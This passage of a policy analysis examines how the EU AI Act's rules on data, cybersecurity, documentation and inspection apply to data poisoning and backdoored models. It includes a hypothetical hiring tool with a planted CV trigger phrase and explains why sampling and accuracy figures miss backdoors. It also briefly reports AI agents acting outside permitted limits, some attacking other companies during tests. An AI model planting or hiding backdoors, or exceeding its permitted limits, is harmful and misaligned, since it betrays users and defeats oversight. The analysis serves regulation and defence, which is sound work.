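An inspector who has a working trigger for a backdoor can demonstrate that a system isn't resilient. This may not prove a breach, because the Act requires only safeguards appropriate to the circumstances and the risks, and the company could reply that no reasonable measure would have caught the backdoor. Proving compliance is even harder, because no existing scanner can show that a large model has no backdoor. A company can only describe the precautions it took, so in practice a duty to achieve a result becomes a duty to follow a process.

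Companies must also state a high-risk system's accuracy in its instructions for use, but a company could report the figure honestly for a backdoored system without revealing the backdoor, because a rare trigger barely changes average accuracy.

Nolte et al., in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, analyse Article 15 from legal and machine-learning perspectives and find shortcomings in it. They read its provisions on robustness and cybersecurity as requiring resilience against disruptions to performance. A backdoor that leaves ordinary performance unchanged does not fit this description well.

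Machine learning research on robustness tends to treat accidental and deliberate changes to training data together, but Article 15 of the Act covers errors and faults in one paragraph and attacks in another. If an inspector finds a false medical article in a dataset, which paragraph applies may depend on whether the article's author meant to deceive, and the inspector can't tell that from the article alone.

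A separate rule covers one form of accidental pollution. If a high-risk system continues to learn after release, the developer must limit the risk that biased output will influence later input. This risk resembles the recursive pollution at the top of BIML's list, but the rule doesn't cover a developer that trains a new model on web text generated by other companies' chatbots.

Article 15 tells the Commission to encourage benchmarks for accuracy, robustness and "any other relevant performance metrics". It doesn't mention cybersecurity in that list, though the last phrase could cover it. A useful benchmark for poisoning might test the developer's defences instead of the finished model. An inspector could slip 100 harmless marked documents into the incoming data and count how many reach the training set. If ten got through, an attacker using similar documents would need to plant about ten times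 as many as the attack requires in the training set. The inspector would learn little from this test about how well the defences filter out other kinds of documents.

### What the records can show

The European Commission's *Article 10* lists what developers of high-risk systems have to manage in their data, including how they collected it, where it came from, how they labelled and cleaned it, and whether it contains harmful biases or gaps. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete". Article 10 doesn't mention poisoning or any other deliberate tampering.

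A company can show compliance by producing collection logs, cleaning programs and hashes of each version of the data. An inspector can establish a breach if the records are missing or don't match the data the company used. But even accurate records, like the signed ledger the NSA recommends, can describe a poisoned dataset.

It is also unclear when a poisoned example counts as an error. A picture of a stop sign labelled as a speed limit is plainly an error. But the number sequences that gave a model a preference for cats contained no mistakes a reader could point to, and neither did the harmless facts about the good Terminator.

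Even obvious errors are hard to find by sampling. Suppose a dataset of a billion documents contains 250 poisoned ones, and an inspector reads 10,000 documents chosen at random. The inspector has about a 0.25% chance of finding even one poisoned document, and so could truthfully report that the sample was clean.

### What developers of general-purpose models owe

The duties on general-purpose models are mostly about documents. Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, a developer must do four things:

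- keep technical documentation of the model, including its training and testing, and give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models
- give companies that want to build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits
- have a policy for complying with copyright law
- publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content, using the AI Office's template.

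None of the four duties requires the developer to look for poisoned data. A developer that trains on a polluted web crawl without noticing, and describes the crawl accurately, has met all four. The explicit duty to guard against poisoning falls on whoever sells a high-risk system, whereas BIML would start with the developer of the underlying model.

The public summary resembles McGraw's list of ingredients and has the same limits. Inspectors who want more can ask for the technical documentation, and the Act requires them to keep any trade secrets in it confidential.

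Developers have additional duties if their model poses "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale dangers from the most advanced models. Article 55, as reproduced by the legal website activeMind.legal, requires them to assess and reduce these risks, including those that stem from a model's development, and to report serious incidents. They must also ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure.

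That would clearly apply if a thief used a stolen password to replace a model's weights. It applies less clearly to poisoned comments on other people's websites, since the attacker never enters the developer's systems. The duty to assess risks from development seems to fit that attack better. An inspector could then ask to see the assessment and check whether it covers poisoning at all, which is a modest test, but a company can clearly fail it.

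Developers can use a voluntary Code of Practice to show how they meet these duties. Independent experts wrote the code and the EU published it in July 2025, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), a news report on the Act's enforcement. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is for models with systemic risk. The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral.

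Signing the code doesn't settle whether a company has complied, because the code creates no "presumption of conformity". An official European standard would create one, meaning that authorities would treat a company that follows the standard as obeying the law unless there is evidence otherwise. A developer that neither follows the code nor meets a European standard has to show the Commission that it complies in some other adequate way.

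### Later dates and late standards

Companies don't yet have to comply with the EU requirement that mentions data poisoning. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July, postponed it along with the other requirements for high-risk systems. The start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and is now 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

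The regulation gives late technical standards as one reason for the delay. These were supposed to set out how companies could meet the Act's general requirements. Member states had also been slow to set up the authorities and assessment bodies that would check compliance. Without a standard, there is no agreed measure of "appropriate" protection against poisoning, so a company and an inspector could reasonably disagree about whether a filter or a backdoor scan was enough. The amendments require the Commission to have supporting measures ready in time, but they set no deadline for a standard on poisoning.

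Many systems will be outside the rules even after the new dates. If a company lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date, it can keep selling that type and model without meeting the requirements, as long as the design stays the same. A hiring tool launched in November 2027 could remain on sale for years. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030.

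The exemption could discourage repairs. A significant change to the design brings the full requirements into force, and replacing a suspect model with a clean one might well count as significant. A company that suspected a backdoor would then have to weigh removing it against the cost of full compliance. Regulators could reduce the problem by making clear that security repairs don't end the exemption.

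The amendments moved machinery out of the part of the Act where Article 15 applies directly, and the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the machinery law by August 2028. Any explicit duty to protect a factory robot's AI against poisoning will have to come from that law.

The amendments also connect the Act with the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's general law on the security of digital products. A high-risk system that meets that law's essential requirements also counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15, to the extent that the manufacturer's declaration of conformity covers them. This is close to the view that AI needs only ordinary security engineering. The rule spares companies from proving the same thing twice, but how well it protects against poisoning depends on whether whoever checks a product examines its training data as carefully as its passwords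 and updates.

### What inspectors can demand

The Commission's strongest tool is the power to examine a general-purpose model itself, which *Article 92* of the AI Act allows in two situations. The AI Office may evaluate a model to check whether its developer has complied with the Act, if the documents it has requested are insufficient. It may also investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. In both cases it must first consult the European AI Board, and it can appoint independent experts.

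*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted on 20 July 2026, sets out how much access inspectors can get. The European Commission may ask for the weights, the source code and the infrastructure that hosts the model, and for the means to inspect and change the system's state while it is running. Inspectors can have the same access as the developer's own employees, and the developer must not impose technical limits that would seriously hamper the evaluation.

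As written, the rules give the Commission about as much access to a model as Casper and colleagues recommend. The Commission can also make a developer switch off logs of what inspectors do, which makes it harder for the developer to tailor the model to their tests.

The list of possible types of access doesn't mention training data, which investigators need to trace a backdoor to its source. The list is open-ended, and some employees can presumably see the data, so the Commission could try to demand it. But a developer might object that the power covers access to the model, and that a dataset isn't part of it. The Act is clearer about high-risk systems, because Article 74 gives the authorities access to their training, validation and testing data.

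For a general-purpose model without systemic risk, the main duties are the four in Article 53, and a developer can fulfil all of them without knowing that its model has a backdoor. An inspector who finds a backdoor might therefore have no obvious infringement to charge the developer with, unless the documents turn out to be false or incomplete. This could also prevent the Commission from acting in urgent cases, because it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings only if there is a risk of serious damage and the developer appears to have broken the Act. With a systemic-risk model, the Commission could at least argue that the developer had failed to assess or reduce the risk.

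The AI Office has further powers when the same company or corporate group makes both a general-purpose model and the system built on it. With some exceptions, the AI Office supervises these systems itself. Under the July amendments, it can order the company to explain the system, and it can enter the company's premises in the EU and copy its records. It can also order the company to keep data and documents, which could stop a developer from deleting a poisoned training set before investigators have searched it.

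| Rule | Applies from | Names poisoning? | What could show a breach | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 15(5): make high-risk systems resilient to attack | December 2027 or August 2028 | Yes | A working trigger, together with weak safeguards | That a system has no backdoor |
| Article 10: manage the data behind high-risk systems | December 2027 or August 2028 | No | Missing or false records, or obvious errors | That nobody planted anything in the data |
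| Article 53: document general-purpose models and summarise their training data | August 2025 | No | A missing summary or inaccurate documents | That the sources were clean |
| Article 55: assess systemic risks and secure the model | August 2025 | No | No serious assessment, or poor security | That the assessment found every risk |
| Article 92: let inspectors evaluate a general-purpose model | August 2026 | No | Refusal or obstruction | Anything the inspectors' tools miss |

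Models that were already on the market in August 2025 have longer to meet Articles 53 and 55. The Commission has been able to enforce those two articles, including by fines, since 2 August 2026.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Until then, the Commission depended on developers' goodwill to examine their models. In May 2026, The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* reported that OpenAI had offered access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model. The Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model but had not yet discussed access. Britain's AI Security Institute had already tested Mythos directly, which shows that a government body can get access by agreement, though a developer can also refuse.

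The AI Office first used its new powers on 29 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of formal requests for information. In the first, the Office asked developers about safety and security, including outside evaluations of their models, monitoring after release, and protection against "physical, human and AI-related risks". It sent the second to more than 30 companies that hadn't published detailed summaries of their training data and hadn't taken part in informal talks with the Office.

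The security requests came after AI agents had acted outside their permitted limits, some attacking other companies during tests. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed in October that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies were among the recipients, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026).

None of these accounts mentions a question about poisoning. The "human" risks could include employees who tamper with data or weights, and the answers about protection against such risks might show whether a developer controls who can change the data or weights. But they are unlikely to show whether a web crawl contained planted text.

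Accounts also differ on what the 30-odd companies had to answer. Arab 48 says their replies concerned safety and security, while Mondaq's more detailed account says the requests were about training summaries and copyright. If Mondaq is right, the most widespread action so far concerns the duty that is easiest to check, since anyone can see whether a company has published a summary.

By 11 October the Commission was still reviewing the replies. A request for information isn't a finding that a company has broken the law, but if the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model. A developer that ignores a request or gives a misleading answer can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. Developers can also be fined on the same scale for inadequate security.

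etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported in September that the Commission was also building secure environments to test models itself, and was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them. These would help the Commission use the access it can now demand. To test for poisoning, it would also need specialists who can run and interpret backdoor scanners, and ideally models with known backdoors for them to practise on.

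### An open-weight model in a hiring tool

Suppose a small European company downloads an open-weight model whose developer has not published the training data. The model is a general-purpose one without systemic risk, released under a free and open-source licence. The company fine-tunes it on 20,000 past job applications with recruiters' scores and sells the result as a tool that ranks CVs. It makes its first sale in January 2028, after the rules for listed uses begin to apply.

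The company doesn't normally take on the original developer's duties. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that people who fine-tune a general-purpose model become its provider only in exceptional cases. But the company must comply with Articles 10 and 15 as the provider of a high-risk system, because the Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use.

The company that made the hiring tool will probably assess its own compliance. Among the high-risk uses it lists, the EU AI Act currently involves outside assessment bodies only for biometric systems, such as face recognition. A national authority can inspect the tool later. The AI Office doesn't supervise it, because different companies made the model and the tool.

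The original developer has fewer duties than it would for a closed model. Because it has published the weights along with information about the architecture and how to use the model, the Act exempts it from preparing technical documentation and from giving information to companies that build on the model. It therefore doesn't have to tell these companies about the model's limits, even though the weights don't reveal them. The developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data.

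Article 25(4) partly reverses this by requiring the supplier of a model used in a high-risk system to make a written agreement with the system's provider. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers of most open-source components are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not. The July amendments also allow authorities to fine companies that break this rule.

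It is hard to see how the rule would work for a model that anyone can download. The developer may not know that the hiring company exists, and thousands of others may have downloaded the same file. A licence is arguably a written agreement, but a typical one offers the model without guarantees and probably wouldn't specify the necessary information. If the developer doesn't answer the company's emails, the company can find another model or carry on without the agreement and risk a fine.

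If the company had instead started from a finished AI system, such as a chatbot, and turned it into a hiring tool, Article 25(2) would require the chatbot's maker to share technical documentation, known limitations and ways in which the system fails, and to provide access for testing. But the maker can avoid these duties by clearly stating that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one, and a sentence in the terms of use might be enough.

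The hiring company can produce useful evidence about its own work. It can show where the 20,000 applications came from and who changed them. If the developer published a hash, the company can prove that it downloaded the file the developer released. It can run a backdoor scanner on the weights and show that the software around the model limits what the tool can do.

It can also test the tool. If it tries 10,000 ordinary CVs and finds no serious mistakes, it can be 95% confident that the tool makes such mistakes on fewer than about 0.03% of similar CVs. This result doesn't apply to CVs that contain a trigger.

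The company also can't show that the original training data was clean. Article 10 requires developers to build high-risk systems on datasets that meet its quality criteria, but it doesn't specify whether those include data that someone else used for pretraining. If they do, the company can't demonstrate compliance, because it has never seen that data. Otherwise, the rule covers the 20,000 applications but leaves out what may be billions of pretraining documents that an attacker could have poisoned.

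The original developer has the data and can show which sources it used, how it filtered them and who had access. But it can't prove that nobody planted a backdoor, and it has no way of knowing what the hiring company's fine-tuning added.

Suppose that in 2029 an applicant discovers a phrase that sends any CV to the top of the ranking. Open weights are an advantage here because anyone can try the phrase on the original model. If the original also reacts strangely, the backdoor was probably there before the hiring company downloaded it. If only the fine-tuned version reacts, the more likely source is the 20,000 applications, which the company can search for the phrase. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the original model wasn't trained to rank CVs and its reaction might be hard to recognise.

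If the investigation points to the original model, the hiring company can't take it any further because it has no pretraining data to search. A national inspector who asks the company for everything it holds won't get that data either. The Act lets the company, like any business that builds on a general-purpose model, complain to the AI Office. The complaint would have to allege that the developer broke the Act, for example by publishing an inadequate summary or failing to make the written agreement.

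Perhaps neither party broke Article 15(5), the rule that mentions poisoning. It doesn't bind the developer, because the developer didn't supply the high-risk system, and the hiring company may have taken every precaution an inspector would call appropriate. The applicant who lost the job would have good evidence of a backdoor but might be unable to show that anyone had failed in a duty to prevent it.

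The company would be in a stronger position if it dealt with this before choosing a model. It could insist on a developer that will sign a detailed agreement, keep its training data and search it on request. A small model with readable rules might also rank applicants well enough, which would let the company avoid the unknown pretraining data.
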